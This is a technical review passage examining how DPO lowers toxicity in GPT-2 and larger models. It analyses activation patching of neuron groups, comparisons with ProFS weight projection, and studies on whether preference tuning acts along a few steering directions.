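The return of toxicity is good evidence that DPO had not erased the model's capacity for it. If the seven value vectors had lost their toxic content, making those neurons more active could not have restored so much toxicity. This result and the weight comparison together rule out the idea that DPO works by deleting toxic vectors, which is what ProFS does in the layers it edits.

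Lee and colleagues also take the result as support for a different claim, that DPO reduces toxicity *by* quieting neurons like these. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.245. Suppose that only 0.05 of this came from the seven neurons and the rest from thousands of others. Making the seven active enough could still add 0.25 and return toxicity to its old level, even with most of DPO's changes still in place.

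The perplexity suggests something like this happened. If the intervention had undone DPO, perplexity should have fallen back towards 21.7, but it stayed at the DPO model's level. The altered model therefore matched the original in average toxicity but not in how well it predicted ordinary text.

In Llama 2, comparable interventions on the toxic neurons raised toxicity from 0.138 to only 0.217 or 0.244, reversing 36% or 48% of DPO's reduction. Either the interventions were too weak or much of DPO's effect in this model does not work through those neurons.

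A direct test would set only the toxic neurons in the original model to their post-DPO activations and measure how far toxicity falls. Lee and colleagues did not do this, but Yang and colleagues later did and found that these neurons account for only a minority of DPO's effect.

### Does the reference model keep the changes small?

Lee and colleagues conjecture that DPO spreads its changes thinly because of the penalty for leaving the reference model, which they say discourages each weight from moving far. They contrast their result with 2023 experiments by Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on synthetic tasks without such a penalty and found localized changes in late layers. Yang and colleagues call this explanation "likely", but neither group tested it.

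There is a theoretical reason for doubt. With $z$ again standing for the number inside the logistic function, each pair pushes the weights by

$$\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{non}}\mid c)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{tox}}\mid c)\right)$$

The reference model appears only in $z$, so it affects only the number that multiplies the bracket. It can shrink a pair's gradient once the tuned model has moved far enough, but it cannot make that gradient spread across many weights rather than a few.

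The optimizer could be a simpler explanation for why the weights changed so little. Lee and colleagues used RMSprop, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so an average step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, here $10^{-6}$. According to the conference version, training used about 6,700 pairs rather than 6,000, which is about 1,700 steps. Even if every step went in the same direction, a weight would have moved by only about 0.0017. For the cosine similarity between a vector's old and new values to fall below 0.99, its typical entry would have to be smaller than about 0.012, and most entries in a trained GPT-2 are probably larger. On this estimate, the weights would have stayed close to their old values even without a reference model.

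RMSprop may also account for the spread. In plain gradient descent, the value vector of a neuron with an activation of −0.1 moves a tenth as far as that of a neuron with an activation of 1. RMSprop largely cancels this difference, so the value vectors of nearly inactive neurons move almost as far as those of active ones. Lee and colleagues report only one training configuration, so their results can't separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the reference model.

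Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly on toxicity, but some experiments come close. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured how many weights stay the same during preference tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. 69.8% of its weights stayed the same with the measures meant to keep it near its starting point, including the KL penalty, and 68.8% did without the penalty. In a model tuned with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, 86.5% stayed the same.

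They attribute the small changes mainly to the training texts. A model needs to change less when it learns from texts it could have written itself. DPO on unfamiliar texts left under 8% of a model's weights unchanged, even though DPO always has a reference model. GPT-2 wrote the non-toxic texts in the toxicity pairs without steering and the toxic ones with steering, so the pairs should be familiar to it.

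Their measure counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than $10^{-5}$, so it is not quite the measure needed here. Their models also store weights in bfloat16, where neighboring values near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart, so smaller changes can disappear in rounding. Updates that look sparse in this format might look more like Lee and colleagues' small, widely spread changes in a more precise one.

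*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that in Mistral 7B, both DPO and ordinary supervised fine-tuning left the toxicity of the toxic regions almost unchanged but shifted the activations that reach them. Supervised fine-tuning normally has no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the penalty does not seem necessary for activations to bypass the toxic regions. However, the paper presents the bypass as a hypothesis, and the experiment was not designed to isolate the penalty's effect.

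Sasaki and Sato (October 2026) offer a rival theory in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*. They argue that DPO changes few weights because the two texts in a pair share many words, whose contributions to the gradient cancel. In models from GPT-2 to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, over 90% of the entries in a pair's gradient were close to zero. Sasaki and Sato also expect a few difficult pairs to dominate long training. In GPT-2, the top tenth of pairs accounted for about 11% of the total influence at first and 40–44% after 1,000 passes through the data.

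The second effect is unlikely to explain Lee and colleagues' result, because their training ended before one full pass through the data. The first might contribute, but Sasaki and Sato tested it on pairs of assistant responses, which may share more words than the toxicity pairs. Cancellation should also leave most weights nearly unchanged, but RMSprop can turn even a very small gradient into a normal-sized step.

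Varying $\beta$ would not test the conjecture cleanly. $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model restrains training, but as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out, it also multiplies the gradient. A cleaner test would train GPT-2 on the same toxicity pairs with and without a reference model, using the same optimizer, and compare the weight changes when both models have reached the same toxicity. Repeating both runs with plain gradient descent would then show how much of the thin spread comes from RMSprop.

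## DPO in four models: small shifts across all neurons, compared with a projection

If DPO works mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, lowering them by the same amount in the original model should remove most of the toxicity that DPO removes. Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They tuned each model on the full set of toxicity pairs, then had it continue the challenge prompts with its most probable tokens.

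Their training settings include a KL penalty that the plain DPO loss doesn't have, and they adjusted its weight for each model to protect perplexity and F1. Perplexity still rose in all four models, most in Llama, where it more than doubled, and in Gemma, where it rose 72%. The value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those from before training, even though the listed learning rate is ten times the one Lee and colleagues used.

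### How much the toxic neurons explain

The test uses activation patching, which sets chosen activations in one model to the values they have in another. Yang and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on the last layer of each model and picked the 256 neurons whose value vectors align most strongly with the probe. In the original model, they set these neurons' activations to their averages in the DPO model and changed nothing else.

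| Model | Toxicity: original | After DPO | Original with 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The figure for Mistral is slightly uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives its toxicity after DPO as 0.221. With that score the share would be 18.2%.

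So toxic neurons explain at most about a quarter of DPO's effect, and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. The cut-off of 256 neurons may account for some of the gap between models, because it covers 0.26% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium but only 0.06% in Llama, where a proportional cut-off would be about 1,200. But Mistral has as many neurons as Llama, and toxic neurons explain five times as large a share of DPO's effect there. Yang and colleagues also report similar results with 128 neurons.

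A stricter definition counts a neuron as toxic only if GPT-4o judged at least one of its ten top tokens toxic. This left 59 neurons in GPT-2 medium, and patching them gave 19.7% of DPO's reduction, most of what the 256 neurons achieved. In Mistral it left 14 neurons, and patching them gave only 0.6%. Most of the 16.5% in Mistral therefore seems to come from neurons whose top tokens look harmless.

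An earlier workshop version, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, used a different measure and found that toxic neurons quieted by DPO account for 31.8% of the total movement along the probe's direction. A neuron can account for much of that movement and still have little effect on which words the model writes.

### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues looked at every MLP neuron. Let $a$ be the component of a neuron's value vector along the probe's direction, and let $m$ be the neuron's average activation over the prompts and 20 generated tokens. On average, the neuron adds $m\,a$ along the toxic direction. This product is positive when $m$ and $a$ have the same sign, so a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity adds a little toxicity whenever its activation is negative.

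They kept the neurons for which DPO lowered this product and sorted them by the signs of $a$ and $m$:

| Group | Toxic component $a$ | Activation $m$ before DPO | What the neuron writes | Change that lowers $m\,a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Positive | Positive | Toxicity | Activation falls |
| TN | Positive | Negative | The opposite of toxicity | Activation falls further below zero |
| AP | Negative | Positive | The opposite of toxicity | Activation rises |
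| AN | Negative | Negative | Toxicity | Activation rises towards zero |

The account of DPO as a bypass covered only the TP group. In GPT-2 medium, TP contains 6.9% of the sorted neurons, while AN contains 50.9% and TN 39.1%. In the larger models, each group contains between 20% and 30%.

The difference arises because activations are negative in 87% of neurons in GPT-2 medium but only about half in the other models. Yang and colleagues attribute the negative activations to activation functions such as GELU, which explains GPT-2. But the larger models have gated neurons like those in Llama 2, where each activation is the product of two factors. One factor can take either sign, so an even split would be likely with almost any activation function.

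Some anti-toxic neurons seem to suppress abuse. Reversing the value vector of neuron 1307 in layer 11 of GPT-2 medium gives top tokens that include "darn", "kidding" and "freaking". But the sorting labels every neuron either toxic or anti-toxic, even if its value vector is unrelated to toxicity. Two unrelated vectors in a 1,024-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.03, positive or negative, so the label "anti-toxic" may mean very little for many neurons.

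Yang and colleagues report that activations shift according to the neuron's orientation, falling in TP and TN and rising in AP and AN. This follows by construction, because they had already selected the neurons for which $m\,a$ fell. Since the value vectors barely change, $m\,a$ can fall only if $m$ falls where $a$ is positive or rises where $a$ is negative.

DPO lowered the toxic contribution of 58% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium and 52–53% in the other models, and raised the contribution of all the rest. In each layer, the large total decrease and slightly smaller total increase mostly cancel, leaving a net reduction in toxicity.

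DPO also doesn't shift the most toxic neurons more than others. The correlation between a neuron's activation shift and its alignment with the probe was between 0.001 and 0.004 in all four models, and Yang and colleagues call the shifts "largely random". They can't be entirely random, because 58% of 98,304 neurons is far more than chance would produce, even allowing for neurons that move together. The two results are compatible if many small shifts tend slightly in the useful direction while the few large ones, which dominate a correlation, follow no pattern.

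The shifts are small in only some of the models, averaging 0.66% in Llama but 16.71% in Mistral. Yang and colleagues describe them as spread across "a majority of MLP neurons" in the abstract of the conference version, but wrote "all" in the preprint.

### Patching the groups

Yang and colleagues next patched the groups into the original models, adding one at a time:

| Groups patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
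|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| TP | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| TP and AN | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| TP, AN and TN | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO, for comparison | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

In GPT-2 medium, TP and AN together account for 98% of DPO's reduction. In Llama they account for only 12%, and all four groups together account for 85%. The AN result for GPT-2 is the paper's strongest evidence that nearly silent neurons matter, since a method limited to active toxic neurons would miss more than half of the effect. But the share attributed to each group depends on the order of the groups, and the paper reports only this order.

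In Mistral, patching all of the roughly 71,000 neurons in the TP group lowers toxicity by 0.005, while patching only the 256 most toxic neurons lowers it by 0.052. This difference is hard to explain. Perhaps most of those 256 have negative average activations and so fall outside TP, or perhaps the effects of the other TP neurons offset theirs.

Patching reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral. This is possible because the patch copies only the half of DPO's activation shifts that reduce toxicity. When Yang and colleagues patched the other half, toxicity rose in every model, to 0.853 in GPT-2 medium and 0.536 in Llama. They do not report patching all MLP neurons at once, which would show whether activation shifts in the MLPs are enough to reproduce DPO or whether its small changes to attention and the value vectors also matter.

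The patch may also do more than transfer DPO's shifts. As the paper describes it, a patched neuron takes its average activation in the DPO model. If that means a constant value, the neuron can no longer respond to the text, and one that used to fire just before an insult no longer does. Toxicity might then fall even without DPO. A control would be to patch the original model with its own averages.

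On the other hand, making 57,501 of GPT-2's neurons constant should badly damage its predictions, yet the paper reports that log perplexity stays at 3.08. So the code may instead shift each activation by the difference between the two averages, or perplexity may have been measured without the patch. F1 does get worse, falling from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2 medium and by 5–8% in the other models.

### An activation edit that imitates DPO

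If coordinated small shifts are enough to reduce toxicity, it should be possible to make them without training. Yang and colleagues multiplied the activations of selected neurons by $1-\alpha$ in the TP and AN groups and by $1+\alpha$ in the TN and AP groups. They now sorted all neurons by sign, since they could no longer look up what DPO had done to each one. The four rules amount to a single formula for what a neuron writes along the toxic direction:

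$$m\,a \;\longrightarrow\; m\,a - \alpha\,|m\,a|$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, every toxic contribution shrinks by 1% and every contribution against toxicity grows by 1%. A second setting, which the paper calls $\beta$ (unrelated to the constant in the DPO loss), fixes the fraction of neurons to edit. Yang and colleagues ranked the neurons by their similarity to the probe and preferred a fraction of 55%:

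| Model | Toxicity: DPO | Edit | F1: original | DPO | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

The edit reduces toxicity at least as much as DPO and, unlike DPO, hardly changes perplexity. But it lowers F1 by 5% in GPT-2 medium and by 9–13% in the other models, while DPO keeps F1 within 2% of the original. Yang and colleagues call the drop slight. Editing 80% of the neurons cuts Mistral's toxicity to 0.038 but also lowers its F1 to 0.179.

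The probe was not necessary. They replaced it with a toxic direction computed as the difference between the average embedding of five obscenities or insults and that of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". With 60% of neurons edited, this version beat DPO in Gemma and Mistral and came close in the other two models. F1 fell here too, by 7–12%.

However, some results don't fit this explanation. Extending the edit from 55% to 80% of Llama's neurons lowers toxicity from 0.241 to 0.045, even though the added neurons should matter least if the ranking puts the most strongly aligned ones first. Editing 50% of the neurons with an $\alpha$ five times larger also reduced toxicity *less* than the preferred setting did in all four models, and in Mistral the score was 0.264 instead of 0.125. If the edit worked simply by pushing the stream along the probe's direction, a much stronger push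 should have helped. A control with shifts of the same size but random signs would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in general.

Even without these problems, the edit would only show that coordinated shifts *can* reduce toxicity. In the DPO model, the shifts of nearly half the neurons go the wrong way. The edit discards those and keeps the useful direction, so the name "denoised DPO" fits it better than it fits ProFS. Unlike ProFS, the edit also depends on which side of the direction is toxic.

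### One layer under both methods

An illustration with invented numbers shows how differently the two methods treat the four groups. Suppose a layer has four neurons, one from each group, and a single toxic direction. The DPO-like column shifts their activations and leaves the weights unchanged:

| Neuron | Toxic component | Activation: original | DPO-like | Toxic write: original | DPO-like | Projection |
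|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TP) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 (TN) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 3 (AP) | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.24 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 4 (AN) | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0 |

The DPO-like shifts cut the layer's output along the toxic direction by nearly half. Only 0.05 of the 0.13 reduction comes from neuron 1, the one neuron usually counted as toxic. The projection sets all four toxic components to zero, so the layer outputs nothing along that direction whatever the activations are.

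For neurons 1 and 4, both methods lower the toxic write. For neurons 2 and 3 they move it in opposite directions, because DPO strengthens what these neurons write against toxicity and the projection deletes it. In the four real models, TN and AP make up between 40% and 49% of the neurons in the groups. If a projection removed the probe's direction from every layer, it would therefore work against DPO's change in roughly four to five out of ten of the neurons through which DPO reduces toxicity. (This counts neurons without weighing them, and ProFS uses its own directions and edits only the upper layers.)

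Restoring the old activations makes the DPO-like layer write 0.28 again, because its weights never changed, but the layer with the projection still writes 0.

A projection can also do worse than no edit at all. Suppose some prompt raises the activation of neuron 3 to 2.0. The original layer then writes

$$0.50 - 0.04 - 0.60 + 0.06 = -0.08$$

so on this prompt it suppresses toxicity. Applying the same DPO-like shifts on top, which takes neuron 3 to 2.1, gives −0.21. The projection again gives 0, so it deletes the suppression and writes the most toxicity of the three. How often this happens in a real model depends on how often layers write against toxicity on the prompts in question. It is probably uncommon on the challenge prompts, where ProFS reduces toxicity overall.

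The example also simplifies DPO, since all four neurons move in the useful direction. A more faithful version would add three or four neurons that move the other way.

### A toxic subspace with three directions

The four groups depend on a single toxic direction, but ProFS removes at least two directions from each layer it edits. In a trial on GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with a subspace. They took the 128 value vectors closest to the probe, computed their SVD and kept the top three directions, which promote obscenities, milder insults and sexual words.

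Of all the value vectors, 74.7% had a positive component along at least one of the three directions and a negative component along another, so they were both toxic-aligned and anti-toxic-aligned. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons wrote less along one direction and more along another. Yang and colleagues concluded that they could not assign neurons to coherent groups and went back to the single probe.

These percentages are almost exactly what we would expect by chance. If a vector's three signs were independent coin flips, they would all match in two of the eight possible combinations, so 75% of vectors would have mixed signs. The trial provides no evidence that the three kinds of toxicity are related, or opposed, in the neurons. It shows that most value vectors have no particular relation to the subspace, as we would expect if only a small minority of neurons specialize in toxicity.

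A projection removes components of either sign, so it works the same way when signs are mixed. But mixed signs make it harder to call DPO's shifts a version of the ProFS edit. We can say that DPO pushes the residual stream away from toxicity along a single direction, but a subspace has no toxic side to push away from. Describing DPO as acting in a subspace would first require establishing which way it pushes along each direction, and the neuron-by-neuron signs don't show this.

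Changes that look inconsistent in single neurons could still add up to a consistent shift. For example, if DPO changes what one neuron writes along two toxic directions by $(-0.1, 0.2)$ and what another writes by $(-0.1, -0.2)$, together they change the stream by $(-0.2, 0)$, which is only along the first direction. The first neuron looks inconsistent on its own because its two changes have opposite signs. So the trial doesn't rule out that DPO's *net* shift lies largely inside a toxic subspace. Testing this would require adding up the changes over all neurons in a layer and measuring what share of the sum lies inside the subspace.

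That comparison should also use the right subspace. Yang and colleagues built one subspace from value vectors that resemble a last-layer probe and used it for the whole network. ProFS computes its directions separately for each layer from the paired texts. Nobody has reported how much the two subspaces overlap.

### What a last-layer probe can miss

Almost every number about groups and contributions depends on the probe. Yang and colleagues trained it on the residual stream after the last layer but used it to judge value vectors in every layer. When a neuron in layer 5 writes to the residual stream, 18 more layers can respond to its output before the model picks a word. The probe measures only the part of that output that survives unchanged and points along the toxic direction. Yang and colleagues found the largest reductions in the later layers, and they acknowledge that this may be partly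 because they trained the probe on the last layer's output.

The probes also vary in quality. They classified between 91.0% (Mistral) and 96.1% (Gemma) of held-out comments correctly, but these accuracies are again hard to judge without knowing the share of toxic comments. The top six tokens of Llama's probe include "en", "kommen" and "iyah" along with an obscenity, so its direction may capture much besides toxicity.

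A probe trained on finished comments finds a direction that helps to recognize toxic text, but this may not be the direction that makes a model write it. To check this, Yang and colleagues repeated Lee and colleagues' subtraction in the last layer. Toxicity fell in all four models but stayed above DPO's level in each. Stronger subtraction in GPT-2 medium lowered toxicity to 0.250, compared with 0.210 for DPO, with a log perplexity of 3.34, compared with 3.15 for DPO. Either DPO also changes something outside the probe's direction, or a change in the last layer comes too late to have DPO's full effect.

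Averaging may matter even more than the choice of direction. Most of the 100 most toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium have a slightly negative average activation, both before and after DPO. Suppose one of these neurons usually has an activation of −0.1 but reaches 2 on one token in fifty, just before an insult. Its average is about −0.06, so the sorting puts it in TN, among the neurons that write against toxicity. If DPO stopped those spikes, the average would drop to −0.1, which would look like a tiny shift in a nearly inactive neuron. Some of the apparent small changes across the network could therefore be large changes on a few tokens. Recording activations token by token would distinguish small changes on many tokens from large changes on a few.

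## Does preference tuning act along a few directions? Tests from 2025 and 2026

Small activation changes in every neuron can still add up to a simple change in the residual stream. If a fully trained DPO model differed from its starting model mainly by the same shift along a few directions for every prompt, DPO and ProFS would work by similar mechanisms.

The similarity between weight projection and preference tuning depends on three claims. First, the shift from preference tuning must be low-rank, with a few directions accounting for nearly all of it across many prompts. Second, those directions must match the ones that a method like ProFS finds from paired texts. Third, adding a shift along a direction must have the same effect as deleting that direction. Recent studies give the first claim some support, but they mostly concern helpful assistants rather than toxicity.

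### Why one direction might be enough

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argued that DPO works by shifting a model's activations along a single direction. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, repeat the derivation and state its limits. It starts from a choice between two next tokens after the same text. For a toxicity pair,

$$\log\pi(y_{\text{non}}\mid c)-\log\pi(y_{\text{tox}}\mid c)=\mathbf{h}\cdot(\mathbf{e}_{\text{non}}-\mathbf{e}_{\text{tox}})$$

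where $\mathbf{h}$ is the residual stream after the last layer and the normalizing factor has cancelled. To lower the loss, DPO therefore pushes $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{e}_{\text{non}}-\mathbf{e}_{\text{tox}}$, whatever the text before it.

Jafari and colleagues point out that the identity covers only one next-token comparison. For whole texts, it is exact only at the position where the two texts first diverge. The direction also depends on which two tokens are compared. To get one direction for all pairs, Raina and colleagues also need to approximate the model's response as almost linear near its starting point.

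Whether the pairs share a direction depends on the data. Suppose the toxic and harmless words in each pair differ by 1 in a toxicity entry that all pairs share, and by 2 in an entry that no other pair uses. Each pair then pushes at an angle of 63 degrees to the non-toxic direction, and any two pairs have a cosine of only 0.2. Averaged over 100 pairs, though, the word-specific parts shrink to a combined length of 0.2 while the toxicity part stays at 1, so the average push has a cosine of 0.98 with the non-toxic direction. Pairs that all contrast toxic with harmless text should fit this example better than pairs that mix helpfulness, honesty and safety.

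### How much of the shift lies along one direction

Raina and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2-7B, which they tuned with DPO on two collections of assistant conversations, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's last-layer state from the DPO model's. Most of these shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift. In an SVD of the shifts, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, and one direction also dominated in layers 22 to 30.

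That is strong evidence for a low-rank shift in this model, but "rank one" slightly overstates it. With a cosine of 0.94, about 12% of a shift's squared length lies outside the average direction. If the shifts are about equally long and no other direction holds more than 1% as much as the first, that remainder must span at least 14 other directions. The training setup may also favor a simple result, because Raina and colleagues set DPO's $\beta$ to 1, ten times the value in Lee and colleagues' toxicity experiment. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model nearer to the region where a linear approximation works.

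Subtracting the average shift from the DPO model's last-layer states brought its preference and safety scores close to the original model's. This result is not fully independent of how similar the shifts are, because the last-layer state determines the next token. If every shift is nearly the same, subtracting the average must nearly restore the original output.

A constant shift in the last layer would raise or lower each token's score by the same amount after every prompt, apart from the effect of the final normalization. An assistant that has to refuse some requests and answer others should need more than that. But a constant shift could remove much of a model's toxicity, because many of the offending words are the same from prompt to prompt. Lee and colleagues subtracted a fixed vector from the last layer of GPT-2 medium and achieved about 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, although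 they used a probe's direction rather than DPO's own average shift.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, looked for a low-rank change in the middle of a model. Using 80 preference pairs, he replaced one layer's activations in Llama-3.2-1B with those of its instruction-tuned version and measured the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers. At layer 9, the full replacement raised the gap by 160.3 on average, and a version rebuilt from only four directions raised it by 161.6.

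However, the four directions came from an SVD of the tuned activations, not of the difference between the tuned and base activations. The result shows that four directions describe most of what matters in the tuned model's state at that layer, but the base model's state might compress just as well. To test whether the change from tuning is low-rank, one would rebuild only the difference at rank 4 and add it to the base activations.

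Other details make the result hard to use. According to the text, the four directions keep about 15% of the variance, but the table gives 0.986. A regression meant to identify the layers that matter selected only layer 8, and with a negative coefficient, so larger activation changes there went with smaller gains. The gap is a sum over tokens, so a patch that made all text less probable could raise it whenever the rejected response was longer. The paper describes the tuned model as supervised in one place and labels it DPO in another, so the comparison does not isolate preference tuning.

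### What a fixed vector can reproduce

Another way to test the low-rank claim is to keep the weights frozen, add a trained vector to the model's activations during generation, and measure how much of DPO's gain this reproduces. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes this test in a larger comparison. The vector is trained with BiPO, which fits steering vectors to preference pairs. One task, ConFiQA, tests whether a model answers from a supplied passage that contradicts what it learned in training. The other, TL;DR, compares the model's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones.

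| Task and model | Before DPO (%) | DPO (%) | Trained vector (%) | Share of DPO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B | 59.42 | 88.92 | 81.98 | 76% |
| ConFiQA, Qwen2-7B | 39.26 | 79.30 | 84.91 | 114% |
| TL;DR, GPT-J-6B | 44.43 | 62.11 | 51.86 | 42% |
| TL;DR, LION-Llama-3-8B | 71.39 | 84.67 | 78.03 | 50% |

The vector did well when the model had to choose between two answers but recovered only about half of the gain when it had to write a summary. On the summaries, Zhang and colleagues' method, which makes changes that depend on the current activations, came closer to DPO, with 61.72% on GPT-J and up to 82.81% on LION. Training data and compute differed between the methods, so these shares are only a rough guide.

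The third task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, is the closest to toxicity because sentiment also shows up largely in the choice of words. The model was GPT-2-large, a larger version of GPT-2 medium. Adding constant vectors at four attention heads matched DPO's sentiment score while changing the model's token probabilities slightly less (a KL divergence of about 0.0166, against 0.0183 for DPO). Each vector writes to the residual stream along one fixed direction, so four directions were enough to match DPO on this task.

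Methods with similar scores can produce different outputs. On ConFiQA with Llama, constant vectors applied at every token put the right answer somewhere in 81.93% of outputs, but none of the outputs consisted of that answer alone, compared with 43.99% under DPO.

For general preferences, fixed vectors seem too simple. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used SimPO instead of DPO to train a small adapter on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated assistant responses. The adapter acts at one layer of a frozen Gemma-2 model through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few "features" out of many thousands. Each feature is a fixed direction, often with a recognizable meaning. At each token, the adapter strengthens or weakens an average of 95 features in the 2-billion-parameter model and 58 in the 9-billion-parameter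 model.

In the smaller model, the adapter lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 2.58, about 92% of what full SimPO training achieved. Ferrao and colleagues report that fixed steering vectors did not lower the loss adequately. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues also choose which features to change based on the prompt. They report competitive results on a chat benchmark without changing any weights.

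These findings need not contradict the nearly constant shifts in Llama-2. Raina and colleagues compared one state per prompt, whereas a preference loss covers every token of the response. A model could begin most responses with the same shift and still need different changes at later tokens.

Ferrao and colleagues next switched off the adapter's changes to one kind of feature at a time:

| Preference loss | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
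|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without ethics, safety and honesty features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without style and formatting features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without either kind | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Style features accounted for 58% of the gain in the smaller model and 21% in the larger, while features for ethics, safety and honesty accounted for 1% and 6%, respectively. In the larger model, more than half of the gain remained without either kind of feature.

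The adapter shows what is sufficient to lower the loss, but full training may work differently. The 9-billion-parameter model with the adapter got 0% on grade-school mathematics problems, while the fully tuned model got 77.78% with a slightly higher preference loss. Still, the importance of style is a reason for caution about the toxicity pairs, whose two sides also differ in how casual they are, so DPO and ProFS could share a direction that is partly about tone.

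### Whether the directions match those from paired texts

A low-rank shift would make DPO similar to ProFS only if it lay along the directions that ProFS computes. Nobody has directly compared DPO's shift with those directions in a fully trained model, but several studies compare trained directions with a simpler version of ProFS's, the difference between the average activations on the two sides of a set of text pairs.

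In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such a difference vector with a trained vector in the same layer and with trained changes to the layer's value matrix. The table shows results for the versions trained with RePS, a preference-based objective. In the psychopathy test, the model is asked to pick answers that fit the trait. In the power-seeking test, a judge rates power-seeking from 0 to 4.

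| Model and test | Unedited | Difference vector | Trained vector | Trained value matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, psychopathy (%) | 50 | 53 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, psychopathy (%) | 50 | 55 | 88 | 96 |
| Gemma-2-9B, power-seeking | 1.87 | 2.95 | 3.61 | 3.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, power-seeking | 2.24 | 3.17 | 3.63 | 3.24 |

The trained vector does roughly as well as the trained weights, so a constant shift is enough for these traits. The difference vector is also a constant shift but does almost nothing on the psychopathy test, so the problem must be its direction or strength, not the form of the edit. This counts against the claim that preference training and paired texts lead to the same direction. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced BiPO, trains vectors to avoid the same weakness, arguing that averages over paired texts often misrepresent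 the behaviour in question, especially in safety-related cases.

How closely the shift from preference tuning matches a difference vector may depend on the behaviour. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train low-rank adapters in the attention layers to steer a model towards a concept named in the prompt. In six models, they compared the average shift for each of 150 concepts with that concept's difference vector. The two agreed better for broad changes, such as a different language or output format, than for changes in how a text develops its argument. They note that a low cosine between the two rules out only the difference vector. Some other fixed direction might still fit.

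Toxicity probably includes cases of both kinds. A fixed direction can capture obscenities, which are a matter of vocabulary, but contempt in polite words depends more on context. ProFS's SVD directions may also differ from a plain average. The only direct evidence on toxicity is the overlap between ProFS's subspace and the first DPO gradient in GPT-2 medium. That overlap was well above chance, but most of the gradient lay outside the subspace.

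### Adding a shift is not deleting a subspace

Suppose that DPO did shift the stream along exactly ProFS's directions. Would the two methods then be equivalent? Xu and colleagues write weight updates and steering in one formula, which makes the difference easy to see. If a layer with weights $W$ receives an input $\mathbf{m}$, an edit changes its output by

$$\Delta\mathbf{h}=\Delta W\,\mathbf{m}+\Delta\mathbf{b}$$

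A steering vector changes only the constant term $\Delta\mathbf{b}$, so it adds the same vector whatever the input. ProFS changes only the weights, with $\Delta W=-PW$. Writing $\bar{\mathbf{m}}$ for the average input, we can split its effect into two parts:

$$-PW\mathbf{m}=-PW\bar{\mathbf{m}}-PW(\mathbf{m}-\bar{\mathbf{m}})$$

The term $-PW\bar{\mathbf{m}}$ is a constant shift. The other term removes the variation around the average, which no steering vector can do.

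If a layer writes 2, 0.5 and −1 along a toxic direction at three tokens, the average is 0.5. Subtracting that average leaves 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the most toxic token keeps three quarters of its toxic component. Deleting the direction leaves 0 at all three. The two methods give the same result only when the layer writes the same amount at every token. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of weight updates and steering vectors and found similar curves for both, with preference rising almost linearly at first and text quality falling at high strength. But they did not test a projection, and curves for average behaviour would not show this token-level difference anyway.

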